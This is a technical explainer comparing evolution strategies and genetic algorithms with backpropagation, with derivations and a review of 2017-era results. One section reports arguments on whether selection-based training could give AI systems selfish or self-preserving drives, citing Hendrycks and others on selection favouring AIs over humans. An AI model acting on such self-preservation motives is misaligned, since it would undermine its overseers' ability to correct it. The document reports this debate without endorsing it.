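# Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms as alternatives to backpropagation at scale

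## Training a network by gradient, by evolution strategy and by genetic algorithm

Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms can train a neural network without backpropagation, the procedure behind almost all modern machine learning. Both add random noise to the network's weights, measure how well the altered networks perform, and use those measurements to set the next weights. Engineers and computer scientists devised them in the 1960s, and many researchers later assumed that they would fail on networks with millions of weights. Two industrial groups tested that assumption in 2017. At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots (*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*). At Uber AI Labs, Such, Madhavan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve networks with over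 four million weights (*Deep Neuroevolution*). Since 2025, researchers have also applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights.

### Weights, losses and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoded sentence. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products, and passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and the last layer produces the output. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs good, as measured by a single number. That number is either a loss, which measures error and which training tries to lower, or a reward, which measures success and which training tries to raise. The usual loss for a language model is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. A reward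 might be the points scored in a game. Researchers who work on evolutionary methods usually call the reward "fitness".

Gradient descent lowers a loss by adjusting the weights in small steps. The adjustment to each weight depends on how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes these rates exactly with the chain rule of calculus, by which the rate of change through a series of operations is the product of the rates at each one.

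Consider a toy network with two weights. It multiplies its input, 1, by a first weight of 2, then multiplies this intermediate result by a second weight of 3 to give an output of 6. The target is 5 and the loss is the squared error, which is 1. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss. At an output of 6, the loss changes at a rate of 2 with respect to the output. The output changes with the second weight at a rate equal to the intermediate result, 2, so the loss changes with the second weight at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4. The output changes with the intermediate result at a rate of 3, and the intermediate result changes with the first weight at a rate of 1, so the loss changes with the first weight at a rate of 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each rate from its weight. With a multiple of 0.01, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, the output falls to about 5.74, and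 the loss falls to about 0.55.

The list of all these rates, one per weight, is the gradient. A single backward pass computes the whole list with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once, however many weights the network has. Any method that doesn't use backpropagation has to make up for losing this efficiency.

The chain rule works only if every step from weight to loss is differentiable, meaning that it has a rate of change. In reinforcement learning, where a network acts in an environment and receives a reward, this condition often fails. Salimans and colleagues point to two places where it can fail. One is the choice of action. Suppose a game-playing network computes one number for "left" and one for "right", and the program makes the move with the higher number. A slight change to a weight shifts both numbers slightly but leaves the move as it was, so the score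 stays the same and its rate of change is zero. At the point where a further slight change switches the move, the score jumps and has no rate of change. The other place is the game itself. A trainer can play the game as often as needed but typically has no formula for how moves turn into points, so the chain rule can't be applied to that step. The same difficulty arises when a checker marks a language model's final answer right or wrong.

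### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) illustrates reinforcement learning with a robot learning to play table tennis. With no preprogrammed strokes, the robot tries different ways of hitting the ball, observes the score, and gradually improves its policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions. When the policy is a neural network, improving it means changing the weights, which is difficult because the path from the score back to the weights is broken.

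Policy-gradient methods get round the break by making the actions random. The network outputs a probability for each action and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *average* reward is then a smooth function of the weights even though the reward for any one action is not, because a small change in the weights makes a small change in how often each action occurs. Write θ for the weights, p(a; θ) for the probability of action a, R(a) for its reward, ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights and E for an average over sampled actions. Then

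$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(a)] \;=\; \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\, p(a;\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(a;\theta)\big].$$

The reward appears on the right only as a multiplier, so its derivative isn't needed. Only the logarithm of the network's own output probability has to be differentiated, which backpropagation can easily do. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, runs the policy for an episode, records the actions, estimates the return (the total reward that followed), and changes the weights so that actions with a high return become more probable.

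Policy gradient estimates are noisy. In a game of a thousand moves, a good final score raises the probability of the blunders as well as the good moves, and only averaging over many games separates the two. Salimans and colleagues calculate that the variance of the basic estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode. Practitioners reduce it by giving less weight to distant rewards or by training another network to predict the expected reward from a given situation, though either method can bias the estimate.

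Two refinements matter for language models, where the "actions" are the word fragments that make up an answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, normally uses a predicting network of this kind and multiplies by the actual reward minus the prediction. It also limits each update. Once the probability of an action has moved more than a set margin from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the limit but drops the predicting network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer counts as +0.75 and each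 wrong one as −0.25. These values are usually then divided by the spread of the group's rewards. PPO and GRPO avoid differentiating the reward, but they still backpropagate through the whole network to find how each weight affected the probability of an answer.

### Putting the noise in the weights

A trainer can also add noise to the network's weights instead of its actions, run the altered network through a whole episode and record one number at the end. Neither the game nor the network then needs to be differentiable.

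Evolution strategies are older than most of the networks they are now applied to. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace them to students at the Technical University of Berlin, chiefly Ingo Rechenberg and Schwefel, who wanted to optimise physical objects by experiment. In June 1964 they tested their procedure on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then kept the new setting if it was no worse and otherwise returned to the old one. This procedure beat a method that adjusted one variable at a time and another that followed an approximate gradient. They later applied it to a hot-water nozzle, and the best shape it found was so odd that it took a while for anyone to understand the flow that made it work. Schwefel went on to versions in which several parents produce a larger number of offspring and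 only the best become the next parents, which he and Beyer compare to animal and plant breeding.

The evolution strategy (ES) that OpenAI scaled up in 2017 descends from this work through a later branch called natural evolution strategies. It makes many copies of one parent network and adds different random noise to each copy's weights. It scores every copy, then moves the parent's weights by an average of the noise, weighted by the copies' scores. It then discards the copies and repeats the process from the updated parent.

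Genetic algorithms (GAs) have a separate origin, in the work of John Holland at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. A GA keeps a population of separate candidates, here whole networks, and scores each one. The best become parents, and copies of them with fresh random changes fill the next generation. The algorithm never averages the population into a single parent, so each network has a line of descent of its own. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's career, reports that *Adaptive Computation* 

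in the sense of its title grew out of his early computer models of learning and his reading of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. Holland wanted a general theory of adaptation, for biology as much as for computing, and his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out its mathematics. He gave a central place to crossover, the mixing of parts from two parents. Such and colleagues left crossover out for simplicity, so their networks each have one parent.

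Writers disagree about whether ES is a gradient-based method. Majid and colleagues class it as gradient-free because it neither calculates gradients nor uses backpropagation. Such and colleagues class it as gradient-based because the score-weighted average of the noise approximates a gradient, and they reserve "gradient-free" for their GA. The dispute is partly about terminology, since both groups accept that ES never differentiates anything. But it also concerns whether "evolution" describes what the algorithm does, because the Berlin students' rules kept or rejected a particular candidate, while OpenAI's version keeps none of the candidates it scores.

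### What counts as natural selection

The best-known account of what makes a process count as evolution by natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. His 1978 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, has three conditions: individuals differ from one another; the differences are in some way heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. His 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the population grows taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation.

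None of the conditions requires genes or living tissue, so a computer program can satisfy them. It also doesn't matter that a programmer chose the fitness score. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and adds that variation need not be random. Reproduction is harder to leave out. He describes a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while none of its members reproduce. The mix of types changes, but he is largely inclined to deny that such culling is enough by itself, though it can be part of the process.

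The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a "focused" use of "natural selection" from a "capacious" one. In the focused use, selection is only the effect that differences between individuals have on how many offspring they leave. In the capacious use, it is the full cycle of variation, inheritance and that effect, and repeating this cycle is what can produce an eye.

Ordinary gradient descent changes one set of weights step by step, with no population and no offspring. A GA appears to meet all of Lewontin's conditions. ES is harder to classify because its copies vary and earn different scores, and the scores affect what comes next, but no copy ever becomes a parent. Does either ES or a GA select in any sense that gradient descent does not? If so, would the difference show in the trained networks?

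### Why the answer matters

Some arguments about the motives of AI systems depend on how those systems were produced. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich attribute one such argument to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who held in 2019 that machines have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, since natural selection did not produce them. Heylighen (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that organisms must maintain themselves or die, and that selection removed those that failed, leaving survivors with built-in preferences that serve survival and reproduction. A language model produces outputs for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so on his account it lacks an intrinsic motive for self-preservation.

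If AI systems are safe from such motives because they have not undergone Darwinian selection, a training method that brought it back would weaken the reassurance. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in computers as well as in living things. Training by selection would weaken Heylighen's argument less than Zador and LeCun's, because Heylighen's also rests on what a language model is and how people use it, whatever algorithm set the weights.

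Selection can also act on AI systems outside the training run. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that evolutionary forces will influence which AIs people copy and which they abandon, even under human oversight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise applies Lewontin's conditions to many developers whose different systems compete for adoption. That competition could occur among models trained entirely by gradient descent. Whether ES or a GA adds selection within training depends on how each algorithm uses the scores.

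## How OpenAI's evolution strategy works and what it achieved in 2017

To run the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, the user chooses the number of noisy copies n, the perturbation scale σ, which sets the size of the noise, and a learning rate α, which controls the size of each step. Starting from weights θ, each cycle runs as follows:

1. Draw n noise vectors, ε₁ to εₙ. Each holds one random number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
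2. Give copy i the weights θ + σεᵢ, run it through a whole episode (one game from start to finish, for example) and record its total reward Fᵢ.
3. Discard the copies and update the parent:

$$\theta_{t+1} \;=\; \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

The toy network from the previous section has weights 2 and 3, an output of 6 and a squared error of 1 against the target of 5. Fitness here is the squared error with its sign reversed, so the parent's fitness is −1. In this example, σ is 0.1, the first noise vector is (1, −0.5) and the second is its mirror image, (−1, 0.5). The first copy has weights 2.1 and 2.95, an output of 6.195 and a fitness of about −1.43. The second has weights 1.9 and 3.05, an output of 5.795 and a fitness of about −0.63. Multiplying each noise vector by its copy's fitness and adding the results gives (−0.796, 0.398), and dividing by nσ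 = 0.2 gives (−3.98, 1.99). With α = 0.01, the weights become about 1.96 and 3.02, and the squared error falls to about 0.85.

Backpropagation with the same step size reduced the error to 0.55 and lowered both weights, whereas this update raised the second one. Comparing a pair of copies gives the slope along only one line through the space of weights, and the best direction rarely lies along that line. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of the resulting error in the estimated direction.

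Salimans and colleagues always score noise vectors in opposite pairs, a technique called mirrored sampling. In the example, most of each copy's score is the parent's own fitness of −1, which carries no information about which way to move. Because the two noise vectors have opposite signs, this shared part cancels, and only the difference between the scores affects the update.

### Sending scores instead of gradients

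Most of the work in ES is running the copies, which many machines can share because no copy depends on another. Communication usually limits this kind of sharing. In policy-gradient training, the machines (or "workers") have to exchange whole gradients, with one number for every weight, while an ES worker sends only one number, the score of its copy.

The other workers also need the noise that produced that score. They can regenerate it because a random number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence, and every worker has all the seeds in advance. When the scores arrive, each worker regenerates all the noise vectors and computes the same update, so they all end up with the same new weights. In practice, each worker generates a large block of noise at the start and reads its perturbations from random positions in the block. Perturbations from different cycles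 can therefore overlap, but Salimans and colleagues found no harm in this.

Episodes of unequal length cause a different delay, since workers that finish early have to wait for the rest. Salimans and colleagues cap episode length and adjust the cap during training. A cap of twice the average length, for instance, keeps the processors busy at least half the time. Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022), in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the cap discards information only from long episodes and so biases the update in favour of short ones. They think this could be serious because reward often depends on episode length, as with a simulated robot that earns points until it falls over.

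### Why the plain algorithm was brittle

ES can learn only if some copies score better than others. In some Atari games, randomly perturbed copies of the standard image-processing network tended to repeat one action whatever appeared on the screen, so hardly any earned a reward. Policy-gradient methods are less prone to this problem because they randomise each action directly.

Salimans and colleagues used virtual batch normalisation to get untrained networks to try a wider range of actions. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread over a batch of inputs. The virtual version takes the average and spread from a fixed batch chosen before training starts. This makes an untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image, so its actions vary more. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter rebuilt the method with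 help from OpenAI. They collected the fixed batch by playing the game at random and saving each frame with a probability of 1% until they had 128. For two of the robot tasks, Salimans and colleagues got more varied behaviour by dividing each continuous action into ten discrete levels, so that a small change in the weights could produce a visible change in movement.

They also replaced the raw rewards with ranks, so the best copy counts the same whether it wins by one point or a thousand. This stops a single lucky copy from dominating the update and makes the search less likely to settle early on a poor solution, though it also changes what the update estimates. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, because the scale of the noise is fixed. If the weights grew very large, the noise would be too small by comparison to affect the network's behaviour.

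### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

The robot tasks use MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. The comparison method was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method and the predecessor of PPO. Both methods trained small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. ES reached TRPO's final score on all six tasks in the comparison. It needed about a third as much simulated experience as TRPO on a swimming task, but nearly eight times as much on a two-legged walking task.

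ES had a clearer advantage in elapsed time. On a harder task, teaching a three-dimensional humanoid to walk, it took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, which Salimans and colleagues considered on a par with reinforcement learning. On 80 machines with a total of 1,440 cores, it took 10 minutes, a speedup of about 66 times from 80 times as many cores.

Salimans and colleagues compared ES on Atari with published scores for A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that had trained for a day on each game. ES trained for about an hour per game on 720 processors and scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used a billion frames of each game to A3C's 320 million, but the total computation was about the same. ES runs the network forwards only and doesn't train a second network to predict rewards, which together cut the computation per frame by about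 two thirds. Salimans and colleagues say ES matched A3C on most games with 3 to 10 times as much data, which is generous given that it scored lower on 28 of the 51 games. Some of the gaps were very large in both directions. ES scored 11,200 to A3C's 106 on Kangaroo, and 9.5 to A3C's 552 on Breakout.

Salimans and colleagues wrote in their March 2017 announcement that ES "does not suffer in settings with sparse rewards". This is true when rewards arrive late, because ES uses only the episode's total, but it can't be true when no copy earns anything, because equal scores give the update no direction. ES scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are very hard to earn.

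OpenAI's researchers also reported that the humanoid learned a wide variety of gaits with ES, including walking sideways and backwards, which they never saw with TRPO. They took this as a sign that adding noise to the weights leads to different exploration than adding noise to the actions.

### Noise and the length of an episode

Salimans and colleagues expected ES to do best on long episodes. Their argument compares the variance of the two gradient estimates, meaning how much each would scatter if one repeated the measurement. Suppose that an episode has T actions, that no single action has much influence on the final return R, and that both methods explore to a similar extent. Then approximately

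$$\operatorname{Var}[g_{\mathrm{PG}}] \approx \operatorname{Var}[R]\;\operatorname{Var}\!\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p(a_t;\theta)\Big], \qquad \operatorname{Var}[g_{\mathrm{ES}}] \approx \operatorname{Var}[R]\;\operatorname{Var}\!\big[\epsilon/\sigma\big].$$

The policy gradient on the left multiplies the return by a sum with one term for each randomly chosen action. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the variance of the sum grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions, T. ES draws its noise once, before the episode starts, so the variance of the matching term on the right does not depend on T.

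Policy-gradient methods rarely face the full growth in variance with episode length, because they can reduce it by discounting distant rewards or predicting future ones, though both risk bias. Discounting works well when actions have brief effects, and Salimans and colleagues call it critical to the success of policy gradients on Atari, but it biases the gradient estimate when effects last. The argument therefore favours ES mainly when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and good predictions of reward are unavailable.

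In a test on Pong, Salimans and colleagues varied how often the network chose an action, from every frame to every fourth frame. This changed the number of decisions in a game by up to a factor of four, but ES still learned at about the same speed, in around 100 updates. The result fits the argument, though they tested only one easy game and didn't run a policy-gradient method for comparison.

The formula leaves out the number of weights, and a large number puts ES at a disadvantage. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived upper limits on how many samples each approach needs to get close to a point where the gradient is zero. For noise in the weights, the limit grows with the square of the number of weights and doesn't depend on episode length. For noise in the actions, it grows with the fourth power of episode length and the square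 of the number of values that make up an action. It doesn't depend on the number of weights, because backpropagation computes how the actions change with the weights. These are worst-case limits under smoothness assumptions, so they indicate a trend but can't predict which approach will do better on a given task.

Their experiments followed the trend. In one, a network with 21,840 weights classified handwritten digits and was told only whether each guess was right. Each episode was a single action, and REINFORCE beat a simplified relative of ES. On two MuJoCo tasks with very small policies, adding noise to the actions, as REINFORCE does, worked better than adding noise to the weights when episodes were short and worse when they were long.

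*Exploration in Action Space* (2020), by the same researchers, gives a rule of thumb that noise in the actions is preferable when solving the task takes more weights than the number of values in an action multiplied by the number of steps. For HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task with six values per action and typically 1,000 steps, the threshold is 6,000 weights, and a linear policy needs only about 100. The Atari network of Chrabaszcz and colleagues has 1.7 million weights and makes at most 25,000 single choices per episode, so the rule strongly favors noise in the actions. The rule may underrate ES here, since a task can require fewer weights than the network has, and Salimans and colleagues got slightly better Atari scores from a larger network than from a smaller one.

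### Simple random search and other checks

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tested how much of OpenAI's method the robot tasks needed. They replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each action is a weighted sum of the observations. They dropped the ranks and the ten-level actions but kept the mirrored pairs, which left a core method at least 50 years old. They added three refinements: dividing each step by the spread of the scores, rescaling each observation by its running average and spread, and, on some tasks, ignoring the pairs in which neither copy did well.

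The table gives the simulated timesteps that each method needed to reach TRPO's final score in the 2017 comparison.

| Task | Random search | ES | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 60,000 | 1.39 million | 4.59 million |
| Hopper | 2.00 million | 31.6 million | 4.56 million |
| HalfCheetah | 586,000 | 2.88 million | 5.00 million |
| Walker2d | 8.14 million | 37.9 million | 4.81 million |

Random search needed less experience than ES on all four tasks and less than TRPO on three. On the humanoid, it typically took 21 minutes on one 48-core machine. That is about 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 for the ES run on 1,440 cores. The results support the claim that adding noise to the weights can be competitive with adding noise to the actions. They also weaken the robot results as evidence that ES can train large networks, because these tasks did not need a neural network.

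Mania and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in such comparisons, including their own. The figures in the table come from three runs per task with the best settings they found. When they repeated the training with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. They also removed a reward bonus during training. Several MuJoCo tasks give this bonus for every step without a fall, so the humanoid can get nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps, and random search kept finding policies that did so. Removing the bonus may explain part of random search's lead over ES on Hopper and Walker2d.

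Mania and colleagues' humanoids walked backwards, hopped on one leg and moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared in the runs that learned slowly, so they may partly reflect searches stuck in mediocre solutions, not just better exploration. Mania and colleagues also note that earlier work, which used a version of PPO, had already found multiple humanoid gaits.

Later ablations, which remove parts of a method one at a time, again suggested that the engineering mattered. According to *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019), OpenAI's version was effective because of optimisation and normalisation techniques common in neural-network research. Similarly, Mania and colleagues could not train the humanoid at all without rescaling the observations. The 2019 experiments also showed that a reward function that suits PPO may not suit ES, and vice versa,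 apparently in part because PPO's policies choose actions partly at random while evolved policies usually don't. A comparison that uses rewards designed for one method can therefore understate how well the other performs.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested their reimplementation of OpenAI's evolution strategy on eight Atari games and got scores roughly in line with the published ones, but the scores varied widely between runs. On Q*bert, three one-hour runs ended at 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250 points, while Salimans and colleagues had reported 147.5. With that much variation, the tally of 23 games to 28 could easily have come out differently.

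They then tried a plain evolution strategy from the 1970s, which scored 798 copies, kept the best 50 and used their weighted average as the next parent. It kept virtual batch normalisation but had no mirrored pairs, weight decay or modern optimiser. After five hours of training, it did significantly better than OpenAI's version in 9 of 24 paired runs and worse in 7, with no clear difference in the other 8.

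## Why the evolution strategy's update is an estimate of a gradient

OpenAI's update averages the noise from all the copies, weighted by their scores, instead of selecting the best copies. This average estimates a gradient, and a short derivation shows which one.

### The gradient of an average

Let F(θ) be the fitness of a network with weights θ. F may have jumps and flat stretches, so its own gradient may be useless or missing. Salimans and colleagues therefore maximise the average fitness of networks in a Gaussian cloud around θ:

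$$J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The smoothed objective J is a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective F. Suppose a network has a single weight and F is 0 when the weight is negative and 1 otherwise. The slope of F is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. J(θ) is the probability that θ + σε is not negative, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ increases. With σ = 0.1, the slope of J at θ = 0 is about 4.

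To find the gradient of J, write z = θ + σε for the weights of a copy and p(z; θ) for the density of the cloud at z. The average is then an integral in which θ appears only in the density:

$$J(\theta) \;=\; \int F(z)\,p(z;\theta)\,dz .$$

Differentiating with respect to θ therefore leaves F alone. The gradient of a density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm. For the Gaussian cloud, the logarithm is −‖z − θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which is ε/σ. Hence

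$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;=\; \int F(z)\,p(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(z;\theta)\,dz \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The ES update replaces the expectation on the right with an average over n copies. Any one update contains sampling error, but the expected update is exactly α times the gradient of J.

Policy-gradient methods apply the same step to the probability of an action, while ES applies it to a Gaussian density. The gradient of that density's logarithm is ε/σ for any network, so ES needs no backpropagation.

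*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) compares two ways to derive this update. Stochastic smoothing replaces F with a differentiable substitute, while natural evolution strategies improve a whole distribution of candidates. When that distribution is a Gaussian with equal width in every direction, the two methods give the same update up to a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Because the noise has a mean of zero, E[Fε] is also the covariance between fitness and noise. A similar covariance appears in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe change under selection.

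### Slopes along random lines

Multiplying the noise by a fixed number and averaging gives zero, so E[F(θ)ε] = 0. Subtracting this term changes nothing on average, but it makes the formula easier to interpret:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\theta)}{\sigma}\;\epsilon\right].$$

The fraction is a finite difference, the change in fitness divided by the size of the step that caused it. When σ is small, the fraction is close to the slope of F along the direction ε. Each copy therefore contributes its noise vector multiplied by the approximate slope in that direction.

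For example, the toy network with weights 2 and 3 has a true fitness gradient of (−6, −4), so the slope along the noise vector (1, −0.5) is −6 × 1 + (−4) × (−0.5) = −4. Multiplying the noise vector by this slope gives (−4, 2), which is close to the (−3.98, 1.99) that the mirrored pair gave in the earlier calculation.

The textbook finite-difference method changes one weight at a time and measures the effect of each change, so a network with n weights needs n + 1 runs. ES changes all the weights at once, in random directions, and can stop after any number of runs. Salimans and colleagues note that ES would become the finite-difference method if each worker changed only a single weight.

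A second example shows how several slopes combine. Suppose F = 3x + y, the starting point is the origin and σ is 0.1. The true gradient is (3, 1) everywhere.

- The first pair of copies uses the noise vector (1, 0.5) and its opposite. Their fitnesses are 0.35 and −0.35. The difference of 0.7, divided by 2σ = 0.2, is a slope of 3.5, so the pair's estimate is 3.5 × (1, 0.5) = (3.5, 1.75).
- The second pair uses (−0.5, 1) and its opposite. Their fitnesses are −0.05 and 0.05, the slope is −0.5, and the estimate is −0.5 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.25, −0.5).

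Neither estimate points along (3, 1), and the second has the wrong sign for y. Their average is (1.875, 0.625), which equals 0.625 × (3, 1), so it points along the true gradient.

The result is exact only because the two noise vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so together they weight every direction equally. If the second vector had been (1, 1), its slope would have been 4 and its estimate (4, 4). The average would have been (3.75, 2.875), about 19 degrees away from the true gradient. Randomly drawn vectors are seldom all perpendicular, and training a network with millions of weights usually involves far fewer copies than weights, so most directions go unmeasured.

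Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, proved that ES and a random version of finite differences become equivalent in large networks. Their finite-difference method divides each change in fitness by the length of the perturbation, while ES does not. This hardly matters in high dimensions, where Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length. With d weights, the typical length is σ√d and its standard deviation is only about 0.7σ. In a network with three million weights, lengths vary by about 0.04%, so dividing by them is almost the same as dividing by a constant. The finite-difference method also subtracts the parent's fitness. The effect of omitting this step shrinks as the number of copies grows, and mirrored pairs eliminate it.

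Both methods estimate the gradient of J, which can differ from the gradient of F. If F is linear or quadratic, the two gradients are equal for any σ, because the average gradient of F over symmetric perturbations equals its gradient at the unperturbed point. For other functions, the difference can be large. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) constructs a function for which it grows in proportion to σ√d, the typical length of a perturbation. A σ that is small enough for one network may therefore be too large for a bigger one.

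Raisbeck and colleagues suspect that ES succeeded in 2017 because it approximated the ordinary gradient, and they regard ES as a smaller advance than it first seemed. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018), Lehman, Chen and colleagues emphasize the difference between the two objectives more. When σ is large, this difference can lead ES towards weights that tolerate perturbation.

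### How closely the estimate follows the true gradient

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their alignment. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The expected alignment of the ES estimate with the true gradient depends mainly on the number of independent directions n and the number of weights d. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) derive this expected alignment in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* by splitting each noise vector into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it.

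Suppose that F is a straight slope near θ, with gradient g, and that the scores contain no noise. Write each noise vector as εᵢ = uᵢĝ + εᵢ⊥, where ĝ is a vector of length 1 along the gradient, uᵢ is a standard normal number, and εᵢ⊥ is the rest of the noise. The slope along εᵢ is uᵢ‖g‖, because moving at right angles to the gradient doesn't change F. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat g_{\mathrm{ES}} \;=\; \frac{\|g\|}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\epsilon_i \;=\; \|g\|\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2}_{\text{about } 1}\;\hat g \;+\; \frac{\|g\|}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\epsilon_i^{\perp}.$$

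The first part has a length of about ‖g‖ because the squares uᵢ² average 1. The second part is pure error. Each of its n terms points in its own random direction and has an expected squared length of d − 1, so the terms add like the steps of a random walk. After division by n, the error has a typical length of ‖g‖√((d − 1)/n). By Pythagoras,

$$\cos(\hat g_{\mathrm{ES}},\, g) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/n}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \quad \text{when } n \ll d .$$

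*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) gives almost the same result for squared lengths. On a straight slope without noise, the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient is (n + 2)/(d + n + 1).

Doubling the alignment thus takes about four times as many directions. With as many random directions as weights, the alignment is only about 0.71, because the directions overlap. Changing the weights one at a time would use the same number of directions and give the exact gradient of a straight slope. A mirrored pair counts as one direction, since both copies lie on the same line.

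Dailey and colleagues call √(n/d) the best case. Noise in the scores and curvature both lower the alignment, because they make the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the slope. Increasing σ makes the real differences in fitness larger relative to the noise, but it also increases the effect of curvature, so an intermediate σ works best.

### A test on handwritten digits

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the alignment on a task where backpropagation could compute the true gradient. They trained a network with 3,274,634 weights to classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, using only the ES estimate to update it. Each update used a mini-batch of 50 images and 10,000 pseudo-offspring, the perturbed copies that ES scores and discards. The reward was the negative of the usual classification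 loss, and σ was 0.002. At every update, they also computed the exact gradient for the same mini-batch and its correlation with the estimate, which is nearly the same as the cosine when the entries of both vectors average close to zero.

The correlation averaged 3.9% and stayed steady over 2,000 updates. The exact gradients from two different mini-batches had an average correlation of 39.04%, so SGD also follows a noisy direction, but a far better one than ES. If each mini-batch gradient is the gradient for the whole training set plus an independent error, a 39% correlation between two of them implies that each has a correlation of about 62% with the whole-set gradient.

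Although its updates were only weakly correlated with the gradient, ES reached 96.99% accuracy on the test images, averaged over five runs. SGD reached 98.69% in the same number of updates. A correlation of 3.9% can be enough partly because the errors in successive updates are independent and partly cancel, while the parts along the gradient add up as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. Dailey and colleagues also show that moving at right angles to the gradient does not reduce the reward on a straight slope. It does so only where the landscape curves downwards, and the expected reduction per update shrinks as the number of copies rises.

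The measured correlation fits the formula only if the 10,000 pseudo-offspring represent 5,000 directions. The formula predicts 3.9% for 5,000 directions and 5.5% for 10,000 independent ones. Zhang and colleagues do not mention mirrored pairs, but they very probably used them, as Salimans and colleagues always did. Zhang and colleagues trained on raw rewards and describe no step that subtracts the parent's score. Without mirrored pairs or such a step, the part of the score that all copies share would have added a lot of noise, and the correlation would have changed as the loss fell during training.

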